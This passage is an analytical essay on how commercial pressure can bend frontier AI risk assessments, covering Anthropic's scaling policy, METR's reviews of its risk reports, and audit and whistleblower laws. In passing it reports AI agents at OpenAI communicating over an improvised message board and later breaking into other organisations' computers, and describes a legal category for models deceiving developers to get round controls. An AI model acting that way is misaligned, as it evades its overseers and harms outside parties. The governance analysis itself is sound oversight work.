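Karnofsky worried most about two thresholds, one for models that could substantially help a government's weapons programme and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. People generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its models from hackers working for governments once a model crossed either threshold. The company's leaders thought a model might well cross one within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years.

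Declaring that a model had crossed the line could therefore badly damage Anthropic. Karnofsky also thought a pause would do the public little good, because rivals would carry on. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities and that safeguards were on track, although he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can affect reviewers who are trying to be honest. Suppose that missing a real danger would harm a company as much as a 20-month delay, and that declaring the danger would prevent that harm. If declaring it causes a one-month delay, doing so is worthwhile for the company once the probability of danger passes 5%. If it causes a one-year delay, the probability has to pass 60%. Reviewers who give any weight to the company's interests would therefore need much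 stronger evidence to report the same danger when the delay is longer.

The evidence is often too uncertain to settle how serious a risk is. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against its models helping people make chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In this "grey zone", a careful person could defend either answer, and may choose between them based on the consequences of each.

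Instead of weakening the rule, Anthropic could have kept it and given the risk assessment to someone else. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the assessment and also decide what to do about it. The US Navy's submarine programme also attaches a severe consequence to missing evidence, but it gives the technical judgement to people who are not responsible for the schedule. Reassigning the assessment would not have solved Karnofsky's other problem, however, because nobody could tell Anthropic how to keep out the best-resourced government hackers while still developing models quickly.

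### What fear of embarrassment achieved

Karnofsky's essay also contains good evidence that concern for reputation can make a company safer. The old policy committed Anthropic to making its models hard to trick, or "jailbreak", into helping with chemical or biological weapons. He believed the company had achieved stronger protection than it would have without the policy.

Largely because of the policy, researchers prioritised classifiers, which are automated filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. Other teams then had to build the filters into Anthropic's products, deal with customers the filters had blocked by mistake, and make sure partner companies used them too. Many of these people were busy with other priorities. Karnofsky thought they cooperated because everyone knew the leadership had publicly announced the goal and that missing it would be embarrassing.

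Anthropic also published a report on how these safeguards worked. When staff later discussed weakening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

The prospect of embarrassment helped here because staff could avoid it by building what Anthropic had promised. When a commitment depends on a danger threshold, staff cannot make a model less dangerous by assessing it more diligently, but they can avoid an awkward announcement by judging that the model has not crossed the threshold. Karnofsky concluded that public goals work well when they are ambitious but achievable, and distort risk assessment when they are not.

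### What Anthropic gave up

The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company has dropped its promise to pause alone until its models are safe enough. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risks better. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether either condition is met. It remains free to pause for other reasons.

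A commenter on Karnofsky's essay called the change a broken promise. Anthropic employees had told the commenter more than a dozen times that the policy was a firm commitment, and had dismissed warnings that its security goals were unachievable. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but people who relied on those assurances had reason to feel misled and to wonder whether the company would drop its next commitment once it became inconvenient.

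Karnofsky replied to such criticism that he did not believe any frontier company would pause for long because of a policy like this. If he was right, the critics had lost a promise that would not have protected them anyway. But his reply is hard to reconcile with his account of the pressure on reviewers. Declaring a threshold crossed is only a problem for the company if it expects either to obey the rule or to suffer for breaking it openly. Either expectation would have constrained the company, and the new policy removed that constraint.

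He also conceded that nothing in the new text requires a company to write a good risk report. He hoped outsiders would compare the reports and companies with weaker ones would feel pressure to improve them. That can happen only if outsiders can tell a candid report from a reassuring one.

### Who can see the reports and object

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives several groups a chance to notice a misleading report.

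| Safeguard | What Anthropic promises | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal circulation | At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff with ordinary clearance see one with few redactions | Before July, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to the full report |
| Anonymous complaints | Staff can report a breach of the policy to one of several people, including an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's team | A doubtful risk estimate may not breach the policy |
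| Outside review | Compulsory when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information important for judging the risk | Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | May demand an outside review, and must approve the choice of reviewer | Cannot normally block a release |

Anthropic must investigate each complaint and update the board every quarter. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, a board member can receive it. The company also promises to protect people who complain and promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

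The rules for Anthropic's outside reviewers are stricter than those OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face incident. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work must not have close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers should see almost the whole report, and they judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

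Karnofsky gave two main reasons for requiring this review only at a very high level of ability. Anthropic had little experience with it, and an unreasonable reviewer could do damage while the company could not easily respond without revealing secrets. He also worried about finding impartial reviewers, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the work. A nonprofit that refuses Anthropic's money might still hope for donations from Anthropic's employees. METR has another connection, because it worked with Karnofsky in 2023 to develop the original idea for such policies.

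The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gained its powers over outside review in April 2026, is meant to be independent of shareholders. But Anthropic's October filing to sell shares showed that the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not one specialised in AI safety.

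### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the relevant tests were too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

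METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, shows that this result meant little. The lowest answer employees could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant, and four ended up below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted this person as a no and told METR that the employee "was clearly answering something different".

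Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. The survey's wording may have had the same effect, because the key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

METR also objected to the reasoning, because a model that cannot replace researchers might still speed up their work enough to be dangerous, for example by running every experiment while people choose what to study. Anthropic had not ruled this out.

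METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it also had its own test results. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. These are good reasons to believe the model was safe. But Anthropic did not have those months of experience when it released the model, so that experience cannot show that its review was adequate at the time.

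METR published two reviews, one of the original report and one that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and advised readers to consult the first. METR (2026) had also published two versions in March, when Anthropic revised a report on the risk of sabotage. Publishing both versions is a simple way to let a company correct its mistakes without erasing the record of them. Readers of the Hugging Face inquiry, by contrast, saw only the final text.

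### The gap in the safeguards

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The company raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, it also revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological weapons for the worse after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

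These classifiers were Karnofsky's best example of what public pressure could achieve. If the gap opened after the new safeguards began in May 2025, it must still have been open when he published his essay in February 2026. Fear of embarrassment may have helped Anthropic build the classifiers, but it did not ensure that anyone checked whether they covered everything.

Still, Anthropic disclosed the gap. Its policy requires each risk report to discuss important differences between what the company said it would do and what it did, so someone had to look for them. In a commentary also titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He acknowledged that he was assuming the company had not silently left out the worst.

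### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the August report, Anthropic also said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

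The number matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of progress. The company considers this part met if it observes or expects AI abilities to improve as much in one year as they previously would have in two. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

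Anthropic had revised this definition on 8 July, and the August report assessed its models as of a week later. The company explained that AI tools that merely kept progress from slowing down would not meet the threshold. The distinction is reasonable, since the threshold is meant to detect AI rapidly accelerating its own improvement. But Anthropic was still adjusting the standard as its own results approached it.

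In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. However, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. It calculated from one indicator in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

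The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But "not yet" suggests that the threshold was still some way off, when this indicator was only 1.5% below it, a difference far too small to measure reliably. The public statement left out the uncertainty that the private version had conveyed.

This was an early test of Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once an alarming finding no longer required a pause. The private report supports him, because its authors wrote that they might have crossed the line. The public report supports him less, because Anthropic chose the more reassuring description even though it no longer faced that pause. One sentence in a 186-page report is weak evidence of a general habit, but it suggests that the old rule was not the only source of pressure.

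Anthropic's policy entitled at least 200 employees to the full report, and they could have compared it with the public version. Some may have objected internally. The public learned of the difference 83 days later, after METR had read the private version.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Alongside that review, METR published a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

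METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's combined benchmark scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that included other developers' models | 1.4 times |
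| METR's overall judgement | About twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

These estimates cannot settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic achieved without much help from AI, but Brinsa notes that a relatively slow period before late 2025 might make the later increase look larger. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. Staff polls were even less helpful, because employees were estimating how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work (about 12 times, on average), not how much faster the company improved its models.

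Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that their finding of acceleration merely reflected their expectations.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that readers would still have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

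Commercial secrecy explains the hidden evidence more convincingly than embarrassment does. The data METR saw included details of how Anthropic trains its models and forecasts for a future one, which rivals would like to have. Anthropic also allowed the most alarming conclusion to appear, and Mowshowitz thought the hidden evidence probably strengthened the case for acceleration. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares and may not mind investors hearing that its products are improving twice as fast.

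Whatever the motive, other researchers could not check METR's judgement against the missing evidence. Mowshowitz supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

### The threshold is met

Anthropic had already told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it filed a further amendment saying that it had done so. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future research.

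The announcement came five days after METR's two publications. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had also written that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of the report and the policy. METR may have influenced the decision, but the earlier warning to investors shows that Anthropic was already considering it.

The law may also have encouraged disclosure, since investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of a prospectus. That gave Anthropic's lawyers a reason to want the threshold mentioned, whereas Meta's lawyers had worried about what a written finding might prove. Even so, Mowshowitz thought the original version of the filing played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

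It is unclear how much the announcement obliges Anthropic to do. Anthropic must get outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a highly capable model, which it defines as one that it concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. If the company has crossed that threshold only because of what it expects from future models, it could argue that none of its present models is highly capable. Anthropic could then meet its most serious threshold without the outside review that the threshold was supposed to require.

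Anthropic has welcomed reviews it did not have to accept, so it may never use this argument. It could easily remove the doubt by stating that the review requirement now applies. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current.

### What outside review changed

METR's reviews exposed a flawed survey, a miscounted answer and a public statement that hid an important uncertainty. They may also have improved Anthropic's evidence. In May, METR recommended measures that could detect acceleration earlier than a staff survey, and Anthropic's private August report included figures that METR could use to calculate a speed-up. Anthropic may have planned to include those figures anyway.

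In May, METR said it wanted to end Anthropic's general right to block a review's publication. That right still applied in October to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report under an older agreement. By November, METR described Anthropic as having only a right to redact.

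| METR's work in 2026 | What METR had to go on | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| May review of the February report | The report, supplementary documents and answers to questions | Redact it or veto publication, though it did neither |
| September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests of its own | Review and edit it before METR approved the final version |
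| October review of the August report's misalignment section | Only the internal report | Redact it or veto publication, though it did neither |
| November review and assessment of automated research | The private report, internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had done so |

A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers know that a harsh passage might lead the company to block the whole document. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate even though Anthropic held a veto, which suggests that the veto did not make METR timid. A right to redact is still better, because it lets Anthropic remove a fact but not quietly withhold the whole review.

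METR still depended on Anthropic's evidence even when it had more access. For the Mythos 5.1 summary, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic. In the longer assessment, it examined records and interviewed staff, but it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

METR also had no power over Anthropic's decisions, and its main reviews came too late to influence the releases they concerned. It finished its review of the February report on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR's November review covered the models of mid-July, and Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2 four days after that review appeared.

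Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviewers finish before the board and the trust consider a risk report, and that it may later require this. But to influence the original decision, the reviewers would have to finish earlier, before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report.

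## Laws and proposals meant to protect honest review

METR read Anthropic's private risk reports and OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack only because the companies agreed. Lawmakers have begun to make some of these voluntary arrangements mandatory. Most of the new rules start from policies the companies wrote themselves, so what the companies promise in them matters.

### What companies promised about boards and audits

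In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including on several arrangements that could protect a reviewer. A framework got 0% for a practice it did not mention, 25% or 50% for a partial description, and 75% or more for a detailed commitment. Phrases such as "we may consider" lowered the score. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

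| Arrangement | Highest scores | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%, the other nine 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | G42 and Anthropic 25%, Google DeepMind and xAI 10%, the other seven 0% |
| Outside audit | G42, 90%; Anthropic, 75%; OpenAI, 50% | Cohere 25%; Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 10% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | Anthropic and G42, 90%; Microsoft and xAI, 75% | OpenAI 25%, most others 10% or less |
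| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | None | All twelve 0% |

Companies were much more willing to let outsiders in than to give up control over what those outsiders wrote. Even the high marks for outside audit covered less than they might suggest, because Anthropic's audits were to check whether staff had followed the steps, not whether they had reached the right answer ("procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes").

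The scores have weaknesses. SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues work, helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that scored highest for outside audit. Anthropic was scored on its May 2025 policy. Its newer policy lets outside reviewers publish anything except confidential information, so it would probably no longer score zero in the last row. A company can also break a promise that earned it marks. Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised to share its test results.

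Companies can also withdraw a voluntary promise. In August 2025 xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation for either change.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives newer grades, based on evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies on their conduct as well as their documents, so the grades are not comparable with SaferAI's percentages. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Four of the other five failed. The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop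 a deployment independently of the executives.

### Published promises and incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, the law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, makes a company's published framework legally binding. Kodama and Chen (2026), who work at METR, explain its provisions to staff at AI companies in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

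A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, the same maximum as for breaking its framework. A reviewer whose manager wants a softer sentence can now point out that the softer version might be illegal. However, the statute exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company can avoid a penalty for a sincere but biased judgement, which Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest is common among paid advisers.

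The law also limits what companies can redact from published documents. They may redact only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. This list is exhaustive, unlike the one in Anthropic's policy, so companies may not redact something just because it is embarrassing. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But no one routinely compares the two versions, so a false justification might go unnoticed. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, which should make it harder to change a framework silently, as xAI did.

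California law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but this does not count if it happens during a test designed to provoke it. The staff who first saw OpenAI's agents using an improvised message board in May 2026 could probably have concluded that they did not have to report it.

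SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This requirement could matter more if companies do not release their most powerful models. But the state receives only the company's summary, and the law does not require an outsider to check it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A shorter deadline leaves lawyers less time to polish a report, but also leaves engineers less time to find out what happened. Unless regulators treat early reports as provisional, companies will have a reason to say as little as possible in them.

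### Who the law protects when they report

SB 53 gives special protection to employees in California who assess or manage these risks. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial" danger through a catastrophic risk, the company may not retaliate against them for reporting it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

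A more general California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or to someone inside the company who can deal with it. Because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, this protection now covers an engineer who reports that the company skipped a test promised in its framework. Before SB 53, the engineer might have been reporting only a breach of company policy.

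SB 53 also shifts the burden of proof to the company once a member of its risk staff shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This helps the employee because the company usually holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

But SB 53 does not include outside evaluators or journalists among the people to whom staff may safely report. Koch and the other whistleblower advocates recount that Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, says the company told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI says the dismissals were not about safety concerns. Even if Balesni's account is right, SB 53 would not clearly protect those conversations. The law therefore protects a reviewer who goes to the attorney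 general better than one who gives a full answer to an outside evaluator such as METR, although METR is more likely to understand what the reviewer says.

Many useful warnings also do not involve a substantial danger or a breach of the law. The law may not protect a reviewer who says that a survey question was badly worded, or that a week is too short for the planned tests.

### The European code of practice

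The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers whose models took at least 10^25 calculations to train, unless the European AI Office exempts them. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies another way.

The code deals with a reviewer's position more directly than the American laws. Signatories must give their risk staff enough resources, independence, and incentives to estimate risk correctly. They also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks from their models. From August 2026, staff with employment contracts under EU law also have enforceable protection, but this excludes most employees at the American companies' headquarters.

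For each new frontier model, the company must normally bring in independent outside evaluators. The code recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access before release, enough computing power and, where security allows, a version of the model with few safeguards. By comparison, OpenAI's staff tested GPT-4o in one week. A company does not need outside evaluators if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed. It is also exempt if it searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator, which could happen often while there are so few.

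The company still chooses and pays the evaluator, the arrangement that made audits unreliable in Gujarat. But the AI Office can ask for more information and seek access to run its own tests, so the company cannot be sure that a lenient evaluator's findings will be final. Serious incident reports also go to the AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and must include a root cause analysis, whereas OpenAI excluded the causes in training from the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face incident.

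### Illinois's audits and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Once the audits start in 2028, these companies could no longer avoid outside scrutiny by declining to invite anyone. But Gujarat's High Court had also ordered annual audits, and a duty to hire an auditor improves honesty only if the auditor can give a bad report without suffering for it.

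The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team should check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

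| | SB 53 | European code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays an outside reviewer | The company, if it wants one | The company, which normally must have one | The company |
| Who may withhold information | The company, for listed reasons | The company, in what it publishes | The four layers set no limit |
| Who receives the findings | The public and the state | The AI Office, with summaries for the public | The company's board committee |
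| What happens to someone who reports | The law bans retaliation for certain reports | Signatories promise not to retaliate | The four layers offer no protection |

The board committee is the accord's most useful addition. Among the six signatories, only OpenAI had scored above 25% for board oversight in SaferAI's study. An auditor who reports to directors does not depend on the chief executive to pass on bad news. But the company does not have to show the findings to anyone outside it, and the accord creates no new legal requirement.

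Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation and quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling it only "a start". The accord's text leaves room for later laws. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's agents started breaking into other organisations' computers. The accord would help with such warnings only if the internal team or the auditor took them to the board.

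Professional auditors also found the promise of an outside auditor too vague. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in it and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need rules to protect them from careless ones who undercut them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, and such companies stand to gain from standards that keep out cheaper rivals, but cut-price audits were a real problem in Gujarat.

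### An internal auditor who reports to the board

A company's safety team judges its models, but someone also has to check whether the team's procedures work and whether executives follow them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this job to internal auditors, as banks and listed companies do. The chief auditor would propose a work plan for the board to approve, and the auditors would report their findings to the board.

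Such auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or how the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues think that audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger but cost the most, cause the most delay and go out of date fastest. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would examine about one release in three.

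Audits of decision-making cost less and stay useful for longer, because a company changes its approval rules less often than its models. They can also catch many of the kinds of failure seen in older industries. For example, an auditor would not have needed to understand O-rings to discover that the Marshall center was waiving its own launch constraint without telling the officials above it.

Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, with a chief auditor employed by the company and specialists from outside. They acknowledge that in-house auditors raise more doubts about independence, that giving auditors technical data increases the risk of leaks, and that frequent audits take up the safety team's time. They also cite a warning that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. If the chief executive dominates the board, reporting to the board does little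 to keep the auditor independent.

The European code gives this proposal some legal backing. It requires companies to make someone responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It does not require an internal audit department, so a company could give the task to a team that answers to the executives.

### Outside audits with stated levels of confidence

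The word "audit" can describe anything from reading a company's documents to months of unrestricted investigation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to say which kind they have done, using four AI Assurance Levels. At Level 1, roughly the best that companies allow today, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 2, they see more private information and look at the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions. At Level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

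The proposal also answers most of the questions that the White House accord leaves open. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, and the public might see a redacted version. A company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding held, and the finding would expire when those conditions changed.

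Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but say nobody can yet carry out the third or fourth. They have not settled how to pay auditors without making them dependent on the company, and call for urgent work on alternatives. They also worry that the number of auditors will have to grow so quickly that quality suffers, and that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, raises the concern that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

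Some of the proposal's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess frontier models and could gain work from it. Their experience also makes their admission about the higher levels more convincing. That admission means no current audit can assure the public that a company has not hidden something important. A label saying so would be better than the word "independent" alone.

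### Edelman's objection: paperwork as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), a study of American laws against discrimination at work, gives a reason to doubt that any of these arrangements will work as intended. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Companies responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended to one another as good practice. Judges came to accept these measures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

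Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations the law is supposed to control end up defining what it means. In a 2011 study of 1,024 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. In 1998 the Supreme Court also gave employers a defence against some claims of harassment by supervisors. Part of the defence was showing that the employer had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and a policy with a complaint procedure became the usual evidence of that.

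AI companies have even more influence over what compliance means, because SB 53 lets them write the framework that the state holds them to. Few judges can assess a model's test results for themselves. If the state accused a company of misleading the public about a danger, the company could point to its framework, its auditors' reports and its anonymous hotline as evidence of good faith.

There are already signs of a gap between policy and practice. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but criticised the company for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from disparaging it. Scoring companies on their written policies can widen the gap. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best existing commitment on every criterion. A company could do this by copying text from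 other policies, without changing how its managers treat reviewers.

The comparison is imperfect because discrimination, which Edelman studied, is often hard to prove in an individual case, whereas an investigator can rerun a test of a model's hacking ability. Some formal structures also have real effects. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to bring more women and Black people into management, but making particular people responsible for progress worked considerably better. This suggests that rules naming who must act on a warning would work better than rules that only require a procedure for receiving one.

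### Penalties and repeat checks

Regulators can make empty paperwork expensive by checking whether companies did the work it describes and fining those that didn't. Suppose a company saves *S* by skipping a promised test, a regulator checks a fraction *q* of such promises, and the fine for breaking one is *F*. Skipping the test loses the company money on average when *q* × *F* is greater than *S*.

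In the example at the start, the company saved $3 million by not looking for a problem. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not outweigh that saving, even if the state checked every promise, unless it counted more than three violations. The European AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. With a fine that large, checking slightly more than 1% of promises would be enough to outweigh the saving, or a little over 2% if inspectors recognised a skipped or weak test only half the time. Actual fines are likely to fall well below the maximum, so inspectors would need to check a larger share.

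Repeat checks were part of the package that made Gujarat's auditors more honest, but the state later left them out. A law that requires audits but does not fund repeat checks would lack the same safeguard.

Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent body to inspect AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. In 2023 the board found that in 46% of the company audits it inspected, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on at least one point. The figure probably overstates the problem, because the board tends to pick riskier audits. Even so, two decades of inspections and penalties have not made auditors consistently careful, although investors can learn which firms do poor work.

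Lawmakers could answer Edelman's point about the courts more directly by specifying that a policy, a hotline or an audit certificate does not by itself prove compliance, and by requiring the company to show what it did when a reviewer brought bad news. Judges would then have to look at how the company responded to particular warnings, and such a response is harder to produce for show than a written procedure.
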